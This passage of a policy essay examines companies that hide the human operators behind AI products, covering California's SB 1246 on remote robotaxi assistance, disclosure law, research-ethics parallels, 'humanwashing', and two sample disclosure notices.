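
In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle rules that the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) called the most significant update since 2018. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the rules set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants, and expand reporting on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Since July, police have been able to issue notices of alleged traffic violations, which companies must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's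 *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Neither Transport Topics nor Covington lists remote assistance among the events that companies must report.

On 30 September the governor signed SB 1246, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California. It defines a remote driver as someone who brakes, steers or accelerates the vehicle in real time. It separately defines a remote assistant as someone who gives the vehicle information, advice or new goals, and sets no location or licence rule for that role.

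The legislature's findings, however, state that people "providing remote input" must also be in the country, to avoid communication delays. An earlier version of the bill would have required this of assistants too, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and would have set a minimum staffing ratio. GovBuddy's summary gives that ratio as one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, which would have meant 1,000 people on duty for Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000 cars, compared with about 70 in February. As signed, the law lets Waymo keep its agents in the Philippines. Waymo's tool for moving a car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour is harder to classify, because an agent prompts the movement but the steering angles are fixed.

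Much of the law addresses stalled cars. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, cites a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that reportedly stopped about 1,500 Waymo cars. Emergency crews reportedly waited up to 53 minutes to reach a company. The law requires companies to send a technician when emergency officials ask for one. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after the request.

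Companies will have to send the DMV quarterly records of incidents and response times, and the DMV will publish summaries for each company. Companies will not have to report how often people help the cars. They must have enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they expect at once, and enough staff to answer every request immediately. To plan for that, they need the kind of figure that all seven companies withheld from Senator Markey.

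Congress has considered stricter rules on where remote staff can work. A bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require all remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (May 2026). Unlike California's law, it covers people who only advise. The issue came up in February at a Senate hearing where Waymo's chief safety officer testified. Bot Auto, a driverless trucking company in Houston, has since promised to keep its assistants in the country, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

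Training standards and published error rates would address mistakes like the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin more directly than location rules would.

On 16 June, Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to expand reporting for all autonomous vehicle companies. Senator Markey's office (2026) says that these companies currently have to report little safety data. Most of the senators' letter concerns Tesla's claims that its driver-assistance software is safer than a human driver. One question is about Tesla's statistics, which count a crash only if the software was on within five seconds of it. The federal reporting order uses 30 seconds, so a crash in which the driver took control ten seconds before impact would be in the government's figures but not in Tesla's.

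Markey had also introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January, which would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. The stoppage reports would reveal some cases where remote help failed or came late, but not those where it worked.

### Who is owed what

| Audience | What the company owes | Legal source | Must it reveal the operator? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
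| Investors in the US | No false or half-true statements about material facts | Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2); Rule 10b-5 | Only if its other statements would mislead without it |
| Consumers in the US | No materially misleading claims or omissions | FTC Act, Section 5 | If it claims or implies that no person is involved |
| Consumers in the EU | The same, plus information needed for an informed decision | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Articles 6 and 7 | If it claims automation, or the average consumer needs to know |
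| Business buyers | Whatever the contract promises, and no fraud | Contract and fraud law | Depends on the contract and the sales pitch |
| People talking to an AI in the EU | Notice that it is an AI | AI Act, Article 50(1) | No |
| People in the EU whose data a contractor sees | The recipient or its category, and any transfer abroad | GDPR, Article 13 | The contractor, but not expressly that it plays the AI |
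| Emergency services in California, from July 2028 | A technician on request, and notice of fleet-wide failures | SB 1246 | Not how often operators help |
| US road safety agency | Crash reports | NHTSA's reporting order | Not how often operators help |

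## Whether the research rules should apply to products

A company that makes no false claim can usually keep its operators hidden without breaking the law, but that does not settle whether it should. Founders who call their hidden staff a "Wizard of Oz test" imply that the practice is acceptable, because they use the name of an accepted research method.

There is a good case that the research precedent doesn't entitle companies to hide operators. The stronger claim, that companies should have to follow the same rules as researchers, is right about which interests need protection but mostly wrong about how to protect them.

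### Why the precedent is no licence

The argument for the weak conclusion runs as follows:

1. Letting people believe that a machine works alone, when a person is doing part of the work, is a deception that needs a justification.
2. Researchers can justify it because their studies come with safeguards, such as participants' agreement, independent review and debriefing.
3. Companies that hide operators don't normally provide these safeguards.
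4. So a company can't justify hiding its operators by pointing out that researchers do it.

The premise about deception applies only when the company created the false belief or knowingly profits from it, so it doesn't apply to ChatTJB, which tells users that people write the answers.

The premise about safeguards slightly overstates the protections that research participants have. The Common Rule exemption does not require a debriefing, and a review board can waive consent. But under the Common Rule, a study that hides an operator always has a board's approval, the participants' advance agreement to be misled, or both. The investors who read Presto's filings had neither protection, so the argument still holds.

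Unlike the audience at a magic show, a restaurant chain that signs a contract for an order taker has not agreed to be fooled. This weakens the comparison a defender of hidden operators might make to magicians, who also hide how a trick works. *Magic in Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2025) treats the Wizard of Oz technique as related to magic tricks, and cites a suggestion that people could think of robot interactions as performances instead of sorting them into true and false. This may be a fair description of a robot pouring drinks at a party, where no one is relying on a contract.

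The weak conclusion rules out only one excuse for using hidden operators. A company could still argue that the operators harm nobody, or that research rules are irrelevant to business.

### The argument for binding companies

The strong conclusion needs a longer argument:

1. Researchers must follow safeguards because hiding an operator can harm people. A stranger may learn things they would have kept private, they may rely on abilities the machine doesn't have, and they lose the chance to refuse.
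2. Hidden operators in products can harm people in the same ways, often for longer.
3. People exposed to the same harm are owed the same protection, unless the two situations differ in a relevant way.
4. Studies and products don't differ in a relevant way.
5. So the researchers' safeguards should bind companies.

Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a commentary on the American Psychological Association's 1982 rules, describes the main ethical problem as the possibility that participants would have refused had they known the truth. This account of the harm is sound, and it also applies to customers, who might have refused to use a product had they known about its hidden operator. How much harm the product does, though, depends on what the operator can see or hear.

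The argument for applying the research rules to products fails because studies and products differ. Revealing the operator beforehand may ruin a study of how people behave when they believe no person is there, but a drive-through can still take orders when customers know about the operator. The researchers' safeguards are a compromise for cases where telling people beforehand would defeat the purpose, and companies are rarely in that position.

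Applying the research rules unchanged to products would be too lenient in one respect, because a company could deceive its customers as long as it explained later. It would also be too strict, because a burger chain would need an ethics board's approval before a worker could check an order. It would be better for companies to protect the interests those rules protect by telling people beforehand, and to do more when more is at stake.

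### Objections

Companies can argue that customers pay for results, not methods. This is a good argument for a cheap purchase that the customer can check on the spot, but a weaker one when the method affects something else the customer cares about. For example, a contractor who types in a shopper's card details poses a different risk than software does. The method also affects whether the service will stay reliable, as when a storm in the Philippines allegedly delayed nate's purchases. A company that advertises automation is badly placed to argue that customers don't care about it, and if they really don't, the company would lose nothing by disclosing its human operators.

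Hidden operators in AI products differ from the unseen staff of banks and call centres, because customers know that a bank employs people and no bank claims otherwise. But the comparison shows that a disclosure rule needs a limit. If companies had to disclose everyone whose work contributes to a product, they would have to list data labellers and cleaners, and customers would learn nothing useful. A sensible limit is to cover only the people who can see or act on an individual customer's task.

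Companies that don't say who answers their messages may also mislead people more than they used to. Someone who typed into a bank's chat window in 2010 probably assumed a clerk was answering. Today the same person may well assume it is software, so a bank that still uses clerks could mislead customers without having changed anything. The bank could fix this by saying that staff answer the messages.

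Waymo and May Mobility keep confidential how much of the work humans do, but companies facing tough competition do publish such figures when it suits them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on an AI model, found that some parts of AI research and development were becoming automated but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute.

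This figure is a share of code changes, so a reader can work out that roughly 12 percent went through with no such help. The choice of measure matters a lot, because AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code at the same time, and Google could have truthfully advertised either fact. The figure doesn't show how much work people did, since "steer" could mean a one-line instruction or an afternoon of corrections.

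Google's incentive also differed from Presto's. A large human share is reassuring in a report on whether AI research might escape human control, whereas Presto's investors would have taken it as bad news. A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be accurate, because people can take part in nearly every change while AI does most of the work. But someone who had seen only the report would think the laboratory much less automated than someone who had seen only Kavukcuoglu's remark.

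When a company has a good reason to keep its figures secret, an outsider can check them in private. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

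Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An intervention rate is simpler to audit. The auditor would have to agree on a definition with the company and check a count. Waymo could then publish one audited national figure and keep the finer breakdown private.

Human backup can make a system safer, but companies may worry that disclosing it will scare users away. The safety benefit justifies having operators but doesn't justify hiding them. In the experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues, participants ranked the robot as more secure when they knew a person was helping, although some of their other answers suggested the opposite. Waymo describes its remote agents publicly and its business has kept growing, though many riders may never have read about them.

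Health services are a harder case. Gratch and colleagues found that people feared judgement less when they thought only a computer was listening. Some users of a symptom checker might therefore hide something important if they knew a nurse could read their answers, and deceiving them might improve their health. But they would be sharing that information because they falsely believed no person would see it. The company could get much of the benefit honestly by offering a mode in which no person normally reads the conversation and explaining when a person would step in, such as when a user seems to be in danger.

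Disclosure could also reduce safety by giving companies a reason to cut back on human help. Presto's chief executive thought that agents who stepped in too often made the software look less efficient. A robotaxi company with the same worry might respond to fewer of its cars' requests for help. Companies that publish a rate of human help should therefore publish an error rate with it, so that they can't improve their record by withholding help the machine needs.

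Finally, research rules protect people used as research subjects, and customers are not subjects. This is mostly correct legally, because the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017) normally does not cover a private company running its own product.

The objection is less convincing when the company uses customers' data to train the software that will replace the operators. UT Tyler's *Key Definitions*, a university summary of the revised rule, defines human subjects to include living people about whom an investigator obtains information through interaction, which the investigator then "uses, studies, or analyzes." A company that saves a customer's messages and the operator's replies as training data does much the same. Legally, though, research must aim at generalizable knowledge. UT Tyler notes that each review board decides what "generalizable" means, but the work of a company that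 wants only to improve its own product would probably not qualify.

The moral difference between a customer and a research participant shrinks, though, if a company trains on recordings of its customers. When a typist enters a customer's order, the customer gives up some privacy and gets a meal. Once the company trains on the recording, the customer is also helping to build something for the company and for other people, as a research participant does. The company needs the customer's consent for this, separate from the agreement to use the product.

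### Which safeguards carry over

The rule that researchers disclose the operator when they report results applies unchanged to products, because a company that gives investors or buyers an accuracy figure is also reporting a result. The company can measure the software without human help, as Kelley did, or state how much human help the figure includes.

The limit on harm should also apply to products, because a company has no better excuse than a psychologist for a deception likely to cause severe distress. A review board would probably not approve a study that led people to confide in invented personas, as Asia's users did, but the service did not need a board's approval.

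The rule that people can withdraw their data carries over to products, but companies should offer that choice before they train a model on the data. A company can delete a recording, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

Products need an equivalent of the consent that researchers get from study participants. A student who turns down a study usually loses little, but a customer who turns down an insurer's only chat window may lose access to the service. Accepting the terms and conditions is therefore weak evidence that the customer agreed to let a hidden person read their messages. An equivalent of research consent requires a notice about the human operator where the customer starts using the service, and another way to get the same thing done.

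Advance notice should replace debriefing, since most products work just as well when users know about the operators. The 1982 rules are a useful guide to what a company owes users if it delays telling them. In the version reproduced in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a researcher with good reason to withhold the explanation takes on a special responsibility to monitor the study and prevent damaging consequences. A company that has already hidden its operators owes existing customers something close to a real debriefing. It should tell them what the operators did and saw and which recordings remain, and let them have the recordings deleted. The FTC imposed a similar but narrower requirement when it made DoNotPay write to past subscribers about the limits of its service.

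Ethics boards don't fit products well, because a board approves a plan in advance and a product may change every week. An outside audit fits better, though a small scheduling app doesn't need one. The auditor would check how the company defines and counts interventions, and its logs of what operators opened. Waymo let TÜV SÜD audit its training and practice, which shows that some companies will let outsiders in, but a useful audit would also cover how often operators help and how often they are wrong. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing, so the auditor should be free to publish that the company withheld something.

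Research rules allow deception only when no honest method would work. This condition does not fit most products, because companies can nearly always tell customers about the operator, and applying the condition literally would ban almost all concealment. The exception is a short test of whether people want a product, where disclosure can spoil the result. Founders running such a test could follow the research rules closely by recruiting a limited group, warning them that some of the service may not work as it appears, setting an end date, and afterwards explaining everything and offering a refund to anyone who objects. They should keep investors out of the group or tell them how the service really works.

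This exception may be shrinking even in research. Eberhart and colleagues point out that most Wizard of Oz experiments have no comparison group of users who know a person is there. They expect that as assistants improve and people get used to them, people may treat machines and humans more alike, which would reduce the need for the deception. Founders could run that comparison cheaply by telling half of their test customers that a person is there.

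### The operators' interests

Research rules do little for hidden operators, because review boards protect participants and the operator is normally part of the research team. Laboratories also neglect operators to some extent. One researcher whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed had given operators some pilot sessions but no specific training.

*(Un)making AI Magic* (2024), a design paper, argues that presenting technology as magic can hide exploitative work and keep users from knowing that a device is monitoring them. Secrecy also spares the company public pressure over workers' pay and conditions.

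A few modest rules would help operators. A company should tell them what users believe about the service, which Asia never learned, and let them answer truthfully when a user sincerely asks whether a person is there. Confidentiality agreements should protect customers' data without stopping workers from describing their job to their families. Operators should also be able to refuse a sexual or distressing conversation without losing pay.

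Disclosure can hurt operators too. Customers may be abusive once they know that a foreign worker is listening, and politicians may push to move the jobs, as Congress has considered for driverless trucks. A notice should therefore state the operators' role, employer and country, but not identify individuals. Companies should also avoid turning a published intervention rate into personal targets, because an operator whose bonus depends on stepping in less often has a reason to let a mistake through.

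### When "human in the loop" misleads

Companies can mislead people by hiding operators, which makes a machine look more independent than it is, or by implying more human control than there is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that writers and sellers increasingly use "human in the loop" to make AI decision systems sound safe without showing what the human achieves. They named the practice after greenwashing.

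The phrase "human in the loop" makes most sense for remotely controlled machines, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends commands to the motors, and a person can join that circuit and change what the machine does. In everyday speech, though, someone who is "kept in the loop" receives information and isn't normally expected to act. Wilson and colleagues object that the phrase blurs these two meanings, so that readers imagine a person in control when the person may only be receiving reports. They add that software that makes decisions about people often has no loop, because the decision doesn't flow back to the many places the information came from.

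Human control doesn't guarantee a good result either. The Waymo agent in Austin changed what the car did, and the car then passed the school bus. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance on decisions and raised it on creative tasks. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance. As software improves, a person who approves its decisions may therefore start to make them worse. But these are averages, and a person could still be worth having to prevent a rare disaster or to take responsibility for the decision.

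Companies have a legal reason to exaggerate the human role. Some of the GDPR's protections against automated decisions apply only if the decision is based solely on automated processing, so a company may try to avoid them by having an employee click "approve". Regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful, but outsiders can rarely check. A company could emphasize these employees to a regulator without mentioning them to investors. Wilson and colleagues also cite Ben Green's warning that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

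Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person is involved in training the system or in its live decisions, what effect the person has, and whether anybody has evidence of that effect. The share of drafts that approvers change is some evidence, but a low share is ambiguous. If approvers change 3 of every 1,000 drafts, the software may be excellent, or the approvers may not be paying attention. The company can find out by adding drafts with known errors to the queue. If approvers catch 90 percent of the planted errors, the software probably made 3 or 4 mistakes in every 1,000 drafts, and almost none reached customers. If they catch 15 percent, it probably made about 20, and 17 reached customers.

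### A rule that depends on the role and the stakes

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose a graded rule for the reverse deception, in which machines present themselves as humanlike. At level 0, the machine makes no humanlike claim. At level 1, it may look or sound human but reminds people that it is a machine. Babel and colleagues think most applications should work this way. At level 2, it lets people believe it has its own aims, which needs a strong reason, such as helping someone learn. At level 3, it claims feelings or a self, which the framework would allow only in rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide.

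The research principle that openness is the default and stronger deception needs stronger justification also works for products with hidden operators. But a scale based only on what users are told about the machine would treat a burger drive-through and a symptom checker alike if both were presented as automatic. A rule for hidden operators should depend on what the operator does and what is at stake.

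The operator's role determines what the company can fairly claim and which figure it should give:

| What the operator does | What the company can fairly claim | Figure that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the whole task | People do this task | None needed |
| Enters the output | Software does the other steps, such as recognising speech | Share of tasks in which a person entered the output |
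| Approves or corrects drafts | Software drafts and a person checks | Share of drafts changed, and share of planted errors caught |
| Advises on request | The machine works alone between requests | Answers that changed what the machine did, per task or per mile |
| Reviews afterwards | The machine does the task alone | Share of records that people review |

The stakes determine how much the company has to do:

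| What is at stake | When this applies | What the company owes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | The operator learns nothing private, and mistakes are cheap and obvious | No false claim, and a truthful answer to anyone who asks |
| Privacy | The operator can see or hear what users would normally keep from strangers | Notice before first use, a way to refuse, and separate consent for training |
| Price or reliance | Someone pays more, cuts staff or invests because the machine works alone | The unassisted completion rate, and what happens when no operator is available |
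| Safety | A slow, mistaken or absent operator could injure someone | Intervention and error rates for the regulator, checked by an outside auditor |

A company has the duties in every row that applies to it. A drive-through company would owe diners little, but would have to tell the restaurant chain what share of orders its software completes without human help. Julie Desk would have to notify its customers because its operators read people's correspondence, even though the software wrote most of the replies correctly. Waymo would have to give regulators the rate it has kept confidential. A company whose reviewers read chatbot conversations could still call the answers automatic, but it would have to tell users about the reviewers. The privacy, price and safety rows would all apply to a home robot.

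Companies would probably argue about which row applies, especially about whether users would normally keep something from strangers. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, even fetching the mail worried some people. A company that is unsure could ask a sample of users before launch whether they would want to know.

Most of the rule costs little to follow. Operators receive their work through some system, so the company can usually count the tasks from its own records. The audit is expensive, so it applies only where someone could get hurt. The rule can also have some force before a legislature adopts all of it, because existing law on deception applies if a company publishes a false notice or rate.

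### Two model disclosures

The companies and numbers in both notices are invented. The first is for a customer-service chat whose operators approve, correct or write some of the replies:

> Software writes most replies in this chat. People who work for our contractor in the Philippines approve, correct or write the rest before you see them. In October, a person did this at least once in 2,150 of 10,000 conversations, and in 600 of those the person wrote a reply from scratch. The person can see your first name and everything typed in the conversation, but not your payment details. We use conversations to train our software only if you agree, and saying no does not affect the service. If you don't want a person to read your messages, you can choose "Software only" before you start. Some questions will then go unanswered, and you can ask those by post or phone.

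The notice counts conversations, because a customer wants to know the chance that somebody will read theirs. Counting messages would produce a much smaller number. If a person handles 2 percent of messages and a conversation has 12 of them, the chance that a person handles at least one is

1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5 percent,

assuming that the help is spread evenly. A company could truthfully advertise the 2 percent, and most readers would take it to mean that a person reads one conversation in fifty.

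The second notice is for a home robot that an operator sometimes drives:

> This robot does some chores by itself. For others, one of our employees in California drives it and sees and hears your home through its cameras and microphones. From July to September, owners asked for 50,000 chores. The robot finished 31,000 without help (62 percent), an employee drove it for all or part of 16,000 (32 percent), and 3,000 were not finished (6 percent). The chores an employee drove took about nine-tenths of the robot's working time. The employee can see any room you have not closed off. The robot announces when a person connects and shows a red light until the person leaves. Anyone in the room can end the session by saying "disconnect". You can turn off remote driving at any time, but the robot will then no longer do laundry or cook, and your monthly price will fall. We delete recordings after 30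 days unless you agree to let us train on them.

The robot's notice gives the share of working time as well as the share of chores, because the chores a robot can do alone are often the quick ones. The spoken announcement is for visitors and children, who never saw the notice. Owners who turn off remote driving pay less because they get less from the robot, and the lower price makes refusing a real choice.

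Both notices use "drives", "reads" or "writes" where marketing might use "expert guidance". Rosén and colleagues warn that even researchers who inform participants beforehand can mislead them through word choice or lack of clarity, and a sales department has more reason than a researcher to choose flattering words.

Many customers will skip even a well-written notice. A company with an honest notice can check whether it worked by asking a sample of users how they think the service operates, and should want most of them to mention a human. Khadpe and colleagues put the same open question to their participants, but wanted as few as possible to mention one.
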